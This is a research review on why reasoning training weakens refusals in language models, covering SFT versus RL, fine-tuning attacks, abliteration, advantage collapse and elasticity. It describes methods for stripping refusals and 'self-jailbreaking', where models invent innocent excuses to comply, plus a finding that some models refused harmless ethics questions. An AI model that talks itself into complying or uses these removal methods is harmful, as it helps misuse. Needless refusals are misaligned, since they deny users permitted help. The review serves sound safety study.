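Reasoning training often weakens refusals, most clearly when a developer uses SFT on long chains of thought. Training a chat model that already refuses harmful requests on maths solutions is a form of benign fine-tuning, like training on the everyday data that weakened Llama 2-Chat's refusals. Heavy post-training would then weaken refusals rather than protect them. RL seems to weaken refusals less, but the evidence for this is weaker than the headline results suggest.

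### R1 and its distilled version against their relatives

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model DeepSeek made it from, and the full R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also includes o3-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, for reference. The models were given 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code, and the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench, which are based on government regulations and company policies. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged safe.

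| Model | AIR-Bench | Cyberattacks | Misuse of a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 |

The distilled model was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all three. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test they ran, but their own jailbreak prompts succeeded less often against the distilled model (74.6% of the time) than against Llama 3.3 (82.1%).

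The full R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench and less safe on the two cybersecurity tests. Comparing these models can't show that reasoning training removed refusals, because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, not from V3 itself.

In both DeepSeek reasoning models, the reasoning text was less safe than the final answers. On the code-tool test, 38.9% of R1's chains of thought were safe, compared with 49.6% of its answers. With jailbreak prompts, the figures were 18.9% and 33.2%. As in the University of Bristol tests, the model sometimes worked through a harmful method before refusing. In milder cases, it noticed the risk early and mentioned related general information while looking for a safer way to help. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, so refusing after working through a harmful method does little to keep that method from the user.

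### Models that talk themselves into complying

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60–95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the non-reasoning models. The reasoning training data covered mathematics, science, puzzles and code. The s1.1 models, which outside researchers made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models, were trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples.

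The chains of thought showed a pattern that Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. Unprompted by the user, the model comes up with an innocent reason for the request, such as that the user may be a security professional or that the question is hypothetical, and then complies. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases for such excuses in s1.1's training data. The models still recognised harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought had already noted that the request was harmful or illegal, and when asked directly, three of the models classified 95–99% of the prompts as unsafe. But self-jailbreaking appeared in only 20–60% of the successful attacks, so something else explains the rest.

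If writing out its reasoning makes a model less safe, turning that reasoning off should make it safer. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow this test because the same weights can answer with or without a chain of thought. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8B model. These increases are far smaller than the jump from under 5% to over 60%.

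That jump is probably too large, because Yong and Bach counted any answer that scored above 1 out of 5 as harmful, and a 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail. They also limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, which may have stopped some models before they reached a refusal. The University of Bristol team, using different requests and scoring, found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered only 2% of harmful requests before any attack, compared with 60% or more in *Self-Jailbreaking*.

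Some of the comparisons also start from the wrong model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained from a base model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a separate test, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 63% of requests. Reasoning training can't have removed refusals that these two starting models never had. *Beyond SFT* has the same problem when it compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reports safety scores of 0.35 and 0.91, respectively, on questions about deception.

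### How much SFT on reasoning removes

The cleanest measurements come from s1.1-32B, because its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had been through safety training before the SFT on about a thousand harmless examples that produced s1.1-32B. Two groups tested both models on 1,000 requests from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions, using different classifiers. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% after the SFT, and Cho and colleagues found a rise from 9.9% to 50.3%.

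Other reasoning data did less harm to the same starting model. Harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 29.5% with LIMO, another small reasoning dataset, and from 9.9% to 27.5% with OpenThinker. Huang and colleagues suggest that models which gain more reasoning ability also become more harmful, but they base this on three models. DeepSeek made one of these, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from a base model rather than the chat model the paper lists.

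The effect also depends on which model is trained. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, define reasoning-induced misalignment as a model becoming less safe after harmless reasoning training, while its reasoning stays the same or improves. They fine-tuned several chat models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful answers to 300 harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

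Two runs on the 14B Qwen model did not meet their definition, nor did runs on Google's Gemma 3 4B or Mistral's Ministral 3 3B. Training the 3B Qwen model on a different maths dataset did not produce the effect either. A model that gets worse at reasoning also fails the definition, so failing it does not always mean that safety survived. Ministral lost much of its reasoning ability without becoming more harmful, and Gemma's safety results were mixed.

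s1.1-7B and the 7B model in this experiment both began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first gave harmful answers to 80% of requests after 1,000 reasoning examples, and the second to 25% after 10,000. The number of examples evidently doesn't predict the damage. The content of the data, the training settings and the scoring probably all contribute, and the two experiments can't separate them.

Zhu and colleagues also found a way to limit the damage. They estimated an internal direction that separates refusing from complying, then penalised the model for moving along it while it learned to reason. This restored safety in both Qwen models and preserved their scores on reasoning benchmarks.

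### Is RL gentler?

RL on checkable problems should disturb refusals less than SFT, because the model learns from its own answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one base model on the same maths problems with each method. Its score on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, fell from 69.2 to about 42 after SFT but was 70.0 after RL. They did not measure refusals.

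Cho and colleagues report that SFT raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points on average, while RL lowered it by 3. The table shows the percentage of answers a classifier judged harmful in their tests of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and three reasoning models made from it.

| Model | Reasoning training | BeaverTails (1,000 requests) | Hate speech (178) | Physical safety (100) | General harm (100) |
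|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 9.9 | 6.7 | 16 | 10 |
| Cho and colleagues' RL model | RL | 15.7 | 6.7 | 14 | 12 |
| OpenThinker-32B | SFT | 27.5 | 5.6 | 35 | 33 |
| s1.1-32B | SFT | 50.3 | 20.2 | 29 | 45 |

RL clearly did less harm than SFT here, but on the largest test it still raised harmful answers by almost six points, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The average obscures this because it includes two RL models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave so many harmful answers before training that it had plenty of room to improve. On BeaverTails, those two models' rates fell from 63% to 53% and 38%. The other four RL models all became more harmful, by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

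The RL runs may also have changed the models less in every respect. Cho and colleagues describe the gain in reasoning from RL as modest at best, whereas SFT raised s1.1-32B's score on the AIME contest from 16.7% to 40.0%. A fair comparison would use RL and SFT runs that improved reasoning by the same amount.

Their theory offers limited reassurance. RL with a penalty for drifting from the original model ends, at its optimum, with

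*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(success rate / β)*,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer's chance of success is unrelated to its safety, the average safety stays the same. Otherwise the change in safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the new probabilities are from the old. For the 32B model they set *β* to 0.001, so weak a penalty that the optimum keeps almost nothing but successful answers. For a problem the model used to solve 80% of the time, χ² is then 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, and the bound allows safety to change by as much as 0.5. The proof also treats each prompt separately. In a real model, training on maths problems changes the same weights that produce the replies to harmful requests.

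Other experiments found that RL does some harm. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from. On prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% after RL and 41.9% after SFT. Stereotyping increased most after RL. However, toxicity is a different behaviour from complying with harmful requests. Some of the SFT models also refused 83% of harmless ethics questions.

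*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on safety data in the last part of pre-training. After the same SFT and the same RL on an arithmetic game, the version with safety data had lost far fewer of its refusals. RL on arithmetic can therefore erode refusals, and the extent depends partly on the model's pre-training data.

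The two models that *Self-Jailbreaking* presents as pure RL cases are weak evidence on whether RL alone weakens refusals. One, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, according to Huan and colleagues, so it had no chat model's safety training to lose. The other, from Nvidia, started from a distilled DeepSeek model, so it had already been through SFT on reasoning. Latif and colleagues tested the mathematics version of OLMo 3 RL-Zero, which also started from a base model. It was slightly safer than that base model on one test (35.1% unsafe against 39.0%) and slightly less safe on the other (39.2% against 35.4%).

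None of this evidence comes from RL at the scale used for R1 or gpt-oss, applied to a model that already refused reliably. A safety loss of a few points in a short run could grow in a longer one, or a developer could prevent it by rewarding safe answers during training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks both gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking as the safest three of 32 models, so a reasoning model can end up with strong refusals. According to the same paper, though, post-training and distillation may systematically weaken refusals.

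### Cheap repairs and the safety tax

Restoring refusals after reasoning training can take minutes. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. This took about ten minutes on eight GPUs, which would cost under $3 at $2 per GPU-hour. One version of the data used short refusals with a fixed line or two of reasoning, and another used refusals with long chains of thought from the SafeChain dataset.

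| Version | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability less but eliminated only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax and say it is apparently unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (2026) tries to avoid it by using RL with several verifiable rewards.

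Later repairs suggest that much of the reasoning ability lost in earlier safety training was due to the training method. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to s1.1-7B's 1,000 reasoning examples and retrained the model from the start. Each safety example contained reasoning about a written safety policy, followed by a refusal. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on MATH-500 or GPQA. In a Llama model, they fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. The repaired s1.1 model still wrote excuses for complying in about 37% of the cases where it went on to answer safely, and a set of varied jailbreaks succeeded against it 19.7% of the time.

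*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* used short refusals like those in the table but trained only a LoRA add-on. A rank-1 add-on, the smallest possible, was enough to make three distilled DeepSeek models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and the models kept most of their reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning changed the weights in many more directions than refusing seemed to need, and the paper argues that these extra changes interfered with reasoning.

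A small amount of safety training doesn't repair every model. *Beyond SFT* reports that 1,000 safety examples written by R1 raised the average safety score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 0.39, but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started out less safe than Granite and ended up safer. Safety examples may work best when they resemble the model's own reasoning.

Training can also be extensive even when it uses few examples. Latif and colleagues used 30 prompts to make a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer while largely keeping its maths scores. But at each step, they tested 30 randomly altered copies of the model and moved the weights towards the ones that performed better.

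### If a small update can add refusals, can a small update remove them?

If the repair that restored a model's refusals was a LoRA add-on, subtracting it recovers the old model exactly. An attacker usually doesn't have the add-on separately. But if the model from before the repair is public, as s1.1-32B is, an attacker can download that version instead of undoing the repair.

An attacker with only the repaired model has to find a similar change by training. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, 100 harmful examples overcame most of the effect of almost 8,000 safety examples, which suggests that this is easy. But those experiments used an ordinary chat model, and Yong and Bach tested their repaired reasoning models only with jailbreak prompts, leaving resistance to further fine-tuning for later work.

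The inference could fail because an update can add refusals by creating one working mechanism, but to remove them it has to disable every refusal mechanism the model has. A rank-1 update shows that one simple route to refusing exists, but a model with years of developers' safety work behind it may have others.

Training methods seem to produce different kinds of refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse by SFT, by SFT with reasoning about safety, and by training on preferences. Adding reasoning changed how all three models arrived at a refusal internally. No method spread refusals across many components, preserved general ability and kept refusals correctable with small edits all at once. Keeping refusals correctable may conflict with robustness, since an attacker can make small edits too.

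Restoring s1.1's refusals may have taken only 50 examples because s1.1 was trained from a chat model that refused, and it could still recognise harmful requests after its reasoning training. The examples may only have linked that recognition to a refusal again, whereas building refusals from nothing could take far more. The effort needed to restore refusals is therefore a poor estimate of the effort needed to remove them, although removal might be just as easy.

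The inference is most plausible for a model that received little refusal training, and received it late. R1 roughly fits this description, since its RL included a safety reward only in the last 400 steps. The inference is weakest for gpt-oss, which OpenAI taught to reason about safety during RL, although further RL still removed its refusals.

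## Why would so much training leave refusals easy to remove?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why refusals might stay fragile however much training a model receives. Some concern what RL teaches, others where in the model a refusal arises, and one treats all safety training as a small change to what the model learned in pre-training. Several could be true at once. Hardly anyone has tested them on a model with as much RL as R1, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

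### RL stops teaching refusal once a model refuses reliably

GRPO, the RL method behind R1, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The model therefore learns only from groups whose rewards differ. Suppose it writes eight answers to a harmful request, refuses in all eight and earns a reward of 1 each time. The group average is 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If seven answers refuse and one complies, each refusal gets an advantage of about 0.38 and the compliant answer gets about −2.65, so the model learns to refuse more often.

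Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, call this "advantage collapse". If a model answers a request safely with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers is mixed is

*1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G*.

The table applies this formula to groups of eight and to groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1.

| Chance of a safe answer | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 |
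|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Chen and colleagues worry mainly about the opposite case, in which every answer in a group is unsafe. When they trained reasoning models with GRPO and a reward of 0 or 1 for safety, all eight answers were unsafe in about half of the groups, and the models learned nothing from those groups either. For Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO lowered the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench only from 35% to 28%. Their method, which also trains the model to imitate safe example answers, lowered it to 4%.

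Chen and colleagues call the all-safe case saturation and consider it the less serious of the two, which is reasonable if the aim is a model that behaves well at release. Saturation matters more for fine-tuning robustness. Further RL on requests the model already refuses would probably add little resistance to later attacks, because this kind of reward leaves almost nothing to learn from those requests. Chen and colleagues tested their models against jailbreak prompts but not against fine-tuning, so they did not measure whether such training adds resistance.

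With graded rewards, training can continue even when every answer is a refusal. If four refusals score 0.98 and four score 0.99, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as four unsafe and four safe answers would get under a 0-or-1 reward. Training then continues at full strength, but it moves the model toward the refusals that score higher, perhaps the more polite ones. DeepSeek's safety reward may have worked this way, since it came from a reward model.

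SFT also saturates, because the gradient towards a word shrinks as the model becomes more certain of it. Advantage collapse can therefore explain why more RL on refusals adds little, but not why refusals learned through RL would be weaker than those learned through SFT.

RL on mathematics doesn't train refusals at all, let alone to saturation, because no maths problem calls for one. It can change how a model responds to harmful requests only as a side effect, and the reward doesn't favour a change in either direction. This is the simplest objection to the stronger version of the hypothesis, that any kind of post-training helps.

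### How little a scored answer tells the model

RL also gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares how much information a model receives in SFT and in RL. In SFT, the model learns from every token of the example, so the information grows with the length of the text. In RL, the model writes the text itself and learns from a single score. If that score only marks the answer right or wrong, it provides at most one bit of information, even when the answer runs to thousands of tokens.

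One Thinking Machines run used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest possible LoRA add-on for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. In the company's experiments, RL with add-ons of that size worked as well as RL with full fine-tuning. R1-Zero's whole training run supplied about 5.3 million bits by the same count, and the company predicts that a small LoRA could reproduce it, but did not test this.

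We can use the same count to compare R1's safety RL with a small fine-tuning attack. The make-up of DeepSeek's question pool suggests that R1 wrote about 16,000 scored answers to harmlessness questions, which would have supplied at most 16,000 bits. A small attack might use 100 harmful examples of 200 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in total. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the information in pre-training text at very roughly 3 bits per token. At that rate, the attack's examples carry about 60,000 bits, nearly four times the maximum from R1's RL on harmlessness.

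Each score also carries at most one bit. If a model refuses 99% of the time, another refusal is easy to predict, so each score carries only about 0.08 bits on average. The 16,000 answers would then supply only about 1,300 bits.

But most of the 60,000 bits in the harmful examples specify particular words and facts, and very few concern the choice between refusing and complying. The count also measures how much a model could learn, not how firmly it learned it. The information argument makes it less surprising that months of RL could leave refusals much as they were, since a model learns so little from each answer in RL, though it can't show that what the model does learn this way is easy to remove.

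### Small changes to the weights

If RL teaches so little, one might expect it to change few of a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. They counted preference methods such as DPO as RL. RL left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for SFT.

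Mukherjee and colleagues found that after thousands of steps of RL, 86.0% of R1-Zero's weights still matched those of DeepSeek-V3-Base. The other 14% is small only relative to the size of the model, since it amounts to about 94 billion parameters, more than the whole of Llama 2-Chat 70B. In the models where they looked at the location of the changes, the changes were spread through nearly every layer.

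The best predictor of how many weights changed was how closely the training text resembled what the model would have written. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. RL changes few weights mainly because the model trains on its own output.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding erases smaller updates. When they repeated their RL training in a more precise format, the model performed just as well but no longer had unchanged weights. RL had been producing updates throughout the network, most of them too small for bfloat16 to record. It is therefore safer to say that RL makes small changes than that it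 leaves most of the model unchanged.

The size of the weight changes also says little about behaviour. In the toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence did. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, the divergence is

*KL(p, q) = sum over all answers of p(answer) × ln(p(answer) / q(answer))*.

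If a model refuses a request 98% of the time and otherwise complies, training that lowers the refusal rate to 90% produces a divergence of 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10), or about 0.05. Lowering it to 5% produces a divergence of about 2.8.

Other researchers have found a looser relationship between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that RL shifts models less than SFT and causes less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and some models that shifted further forgot less.

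Because RL on mathematics changes a model's weights only slightly, it should do little accidental damage to the model's refusals, which fits the finding that it harmed them less than SFT did. It should also do little to strengthen them, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model after RL should face much the same refusals as before RL.

KL divergence suggests another reason why training on refusals might have diminishing returns. If a model complies with a fraction *c* of harmful requests, the nearest model that always complies is at a KL divergence of −ln *c*. This distance is 3.9 at 2% compliance and 6.2 at 0.2%. Each tenfold cut in compliance may take the developer a great deal of training, but it adds only 2.3 to the distance. An RL attack would still need about ten times as many tries to find a compliant answer, but an SFT attack would not, because its training data supplies those answers.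 This argument extrapolates from a result about harmless tasks, and nobody has shown that the distance predicts how many examples an attack needs.

### Where a refusal is decided

Before reasoning models, researchers had two good explanations for why chat models lost their refusals so easily, both summarised in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Once a chat model starts an apology or an answer, it tends to continue. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's internal activations controls whether it refuses. Removing that direction, an edit now called abliteration, switched off refusals with little loss of ability. If refusing depends on a few tokens and one direction, a little fine-tuning should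 be enough to change it.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so its refusal could form at any point in that process. To find out where, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Some prompts led to both refusals and compliance, but answers from the same chain mostly agreed, which means that much of the choice depends on the reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the chain almost fully determined the answer.

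They then took the 32 prompts for which the choice of chain mattered most and restarted the reasoning after each sentence. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning gave average StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same openings had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same 800,000 examples. A distilled model's refusals may therefore be as shallow as a chat model's, but depend on the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. That would help explain why 240 harmful examples were enough for the Bristol team.

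In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled gradually during its reasoning. This would be expected if RL had taught the model to deliberate, but gpt-oss-20b was the only one of the four models that had its own RL training. It is also larger than the distilled models and had different safety training, so RL may not be the cause.

Abliteration worked on all four models, though less reliably than on chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. Some of those edits would count as failures under the 10% limit in *TamperBench*. So refusing and reasoning seem harder to separate in these models than in chat models, at least by removing one direction. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change thousands of directions at once and correct for damage as it goes.

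A second experiment suggests why the chain of thought helps against an internal edit but not against fine-tuning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusing under several conditions.

| Condition | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| the original chain of thought stays in place | 39% |
| no chain of thought | 70% |
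| the model rewrites its chain of thought during the intervention | 94% |

With the original reasoning in place, the model had a written argument for refusing, and most of its refusals survived, but almost none did when the intervention also changed the reasoning. With the rewritten reasoning in place, 48% of the effect remained after the researchers stopped intervening. Fine-tuning resembles the last row of the table because it changes both the reasoning and the answer.

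### The model still recognises harm

Fine-tuning might weaken refusals because the model forgets which requests are harmful, or because it still recognises them but no longer refuses them. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested forgetting as one reason benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. Two papers from autumn 2026 favour the second explanation.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers trained the probes on eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models after benign fine-tuning. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 points.

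The probes read the activations at the end of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply. At the end of the request, they worked as well as ever in all 138 versions. Given one harmful and one harmless request, they scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time, even in a model that by then complied with 92% of harmful requests.

The change appeared just before the reply. At that point, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the versions that kept their refusals. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed in place. The more the gap shrank, the more often a model complied. Most of the shrinkage came within the first 25 of 200 training steps.

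Some of the models were from the Qwen3 family, but the researchers turned their reasoning off, so the experiment doesn't show what happens during a chain of thought. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Still, the reasoning models that reasoned their way into complying in Yong and Bach's tests often first wrote that the request was harmful, which fits the same account.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In its account, the model learned to represent harmful content during pre-training, and safety training routes that representation to a refusal. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

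Guo and colleagues measured how sharply the model's refusals respond to small changes in its weights. In the output side of the last layer, that sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on the 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They also decoded each layer's activations into words. The signal for refusing still grew stronger through the later layers, as before, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights.

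The experiment also counts against another of the 2023 explanations, that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Guo and colleagues selected the harmless examples whose training signal conflicted most with safety and those whose signal conflicted least. Training on either set damaged refusals about as much as training on a random set, so conflict isn't necessary for the damage.

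Deliberate attacks also leave a model's ability to recognize harmful requests intact. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, after which they complied with 97–98% of the harmful test requests. Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. But the researchers trained new probes for the fine-tuned models, so the result shows only that the information was still present, which is a weaker finding than if the original probes had still worked.

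If this account is right, a model's understanding of harm is robust but only weakly linked to refusal. More pre-training or reasoning practice could deepen the understanding without strengthening the link. This would also explain why so few examples restored refusals in s1.1-7B.

Training a model's internal representations directly is evidently not enough to make its safety last. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to guide fine-tuning, which made a model safer. The added safety did not survive further fine-tuning on 400 conversations, even when none of them was harmful.

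### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues offer the most general explanation, and the only one that predicts how fragile a behaviour will be. They argue that a model drifts back towards its pre-training whenever new training disturbs it, because pre-training used far more data than later training. They call this elasticity.

Suppose training on dataset *A* turns model *M* into an aligned model. The aligned model is elastic if there is a simple procedure and a dataset *B*, much smaller than *A*, that turn it into a model *M′* with

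*distance(M′, M) ≤ ε*,

where *ε* is a small constant. Ji and colleagues measure the distance by how well each model compresses the data, which is equivalent to how well it predicts them. Their main theorem is the inverse relationship behind the comparison with joined springs: the smaller a dataset, the more a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to it.

For R1, the theory predicts that fine-tuning should remove safety behavior long before it damages reasoning. If the roughly 16,000 scored answers to harmlessness questions were as long as the average SFT example, they came to about 86 million tokens. The pre-training data were about 170,000 times larger. The second round of SFT, mostly mathematics and code, was about 50 times larger than the safety data, so a small disturbance should shift R1's fit to its safety training about 50 times as far as its fit to its reasoning examples. These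 are loose estimates, and RL has no fixed dataset to count. But the predicted direction matches OpenAI's result with gpt-oss, which lost its refusals and kept its GPQA scores.

Some of the experiments support the theory. Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training error was lower for later versions trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by as little as 0.0002. The earlier answers may have been more predictable, which would give the same result.

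In other tests, safety declined faster at first in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pre-training data. So far there is little sign that the trillion-parameter models of 2026 are the most fragile of all, as they would be if the trend with size continued. Size did not predict the loss of refusals well in Hadetskyi and colleagues' tests, though these used abliteration rather than fine-tuning.

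Fine-tuning attacks also do more than return a model to its behavior before safety training. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples left every safety-trained version of Llama 2 at least as harmful as the base model, and one of them much more harmful. The examples must have taught the models to comply as well as removing their refusals. The theorem can't easily account for this, because it treats all the training data as one pool, regardless of which part came last.

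Jack Morris's modification of gpt-oss-20b fits the theory better, since fine-tuning on a little ordinary web text was enough to make the model write like a base model.

Elasticity suggests that putting safety data into pre-training would make refusals harder to remove, because what a model learns there is the hardest to change later. The results in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* and *Similar Models Learn Differently* support this, and neither depended on extra RL.

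### Would reasoned refusals go deeper?

The strongest reason to expect heavy RL to make refusals harder to remove is that it can train a model to reason about a written policy before answering, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a model can refuse when it recalls a rule, compares the request with it or checks its own plan, so removing its refusals should take more than the single change needed for a chat model that refuses in its opening words.

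Suppose a chain of thought has 20 sentences, and each independently has a 20% chance of turning the model towards refusal. The model complies with a harmful request only if none of them does, which happens 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, of the time. If fine-tuning halves each sentence's chance to 10%, the model still refuses 88% of harmful requests. The chance has to fall to about 2% before the model complies with two-thirds of them.

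The 20 chances aren't independent, which weakens this argument. The same weights produce every sentence, so a single update can lower all 20 chances together. If fine-tuning cuts the chance per sentence tenfold as easily as it would for a single decision, the extra sentences delay the attacker, but perhaps by only a few more examples.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning changes how refusals work. gpt-oss-20b settled on its answers gradually, and abliteration damaged reasoning models more than chat models. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, training on safety reasoning also changed how models arrived at a refusal. But these changes don't necessarily make refusals harder to remove. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that models taught to reason about safety by a stronger model can still be unsure in that reasoning, and it traces their remaining unsafe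 behaviour to the base model, which is close to what elasticity would predict.

The fine-tuning results for gpt-oss are less encouraging. OpenAI, Russinovich and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all removed most of its refusals with RL, so reasoning from a policy doesn't make refusals permanent. These attacks can't show whether it makes refusals last longer, because none of them included a matching model with ordinary refusals.

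No known published study has made that comparison, although it would take little compute. Nguyen and colleagues trained models from the same starting points to refuse, with and without reasoning, and have released them. Someone could fine-tune both versions on the same harmful examples, starting with five examples, and see which stopped refusing last. None of these models had RL on the scale of gpt-oss, so the experiment would isolate the effect of reasoning, and testing the effect of heavy RL would require a larger experiment.
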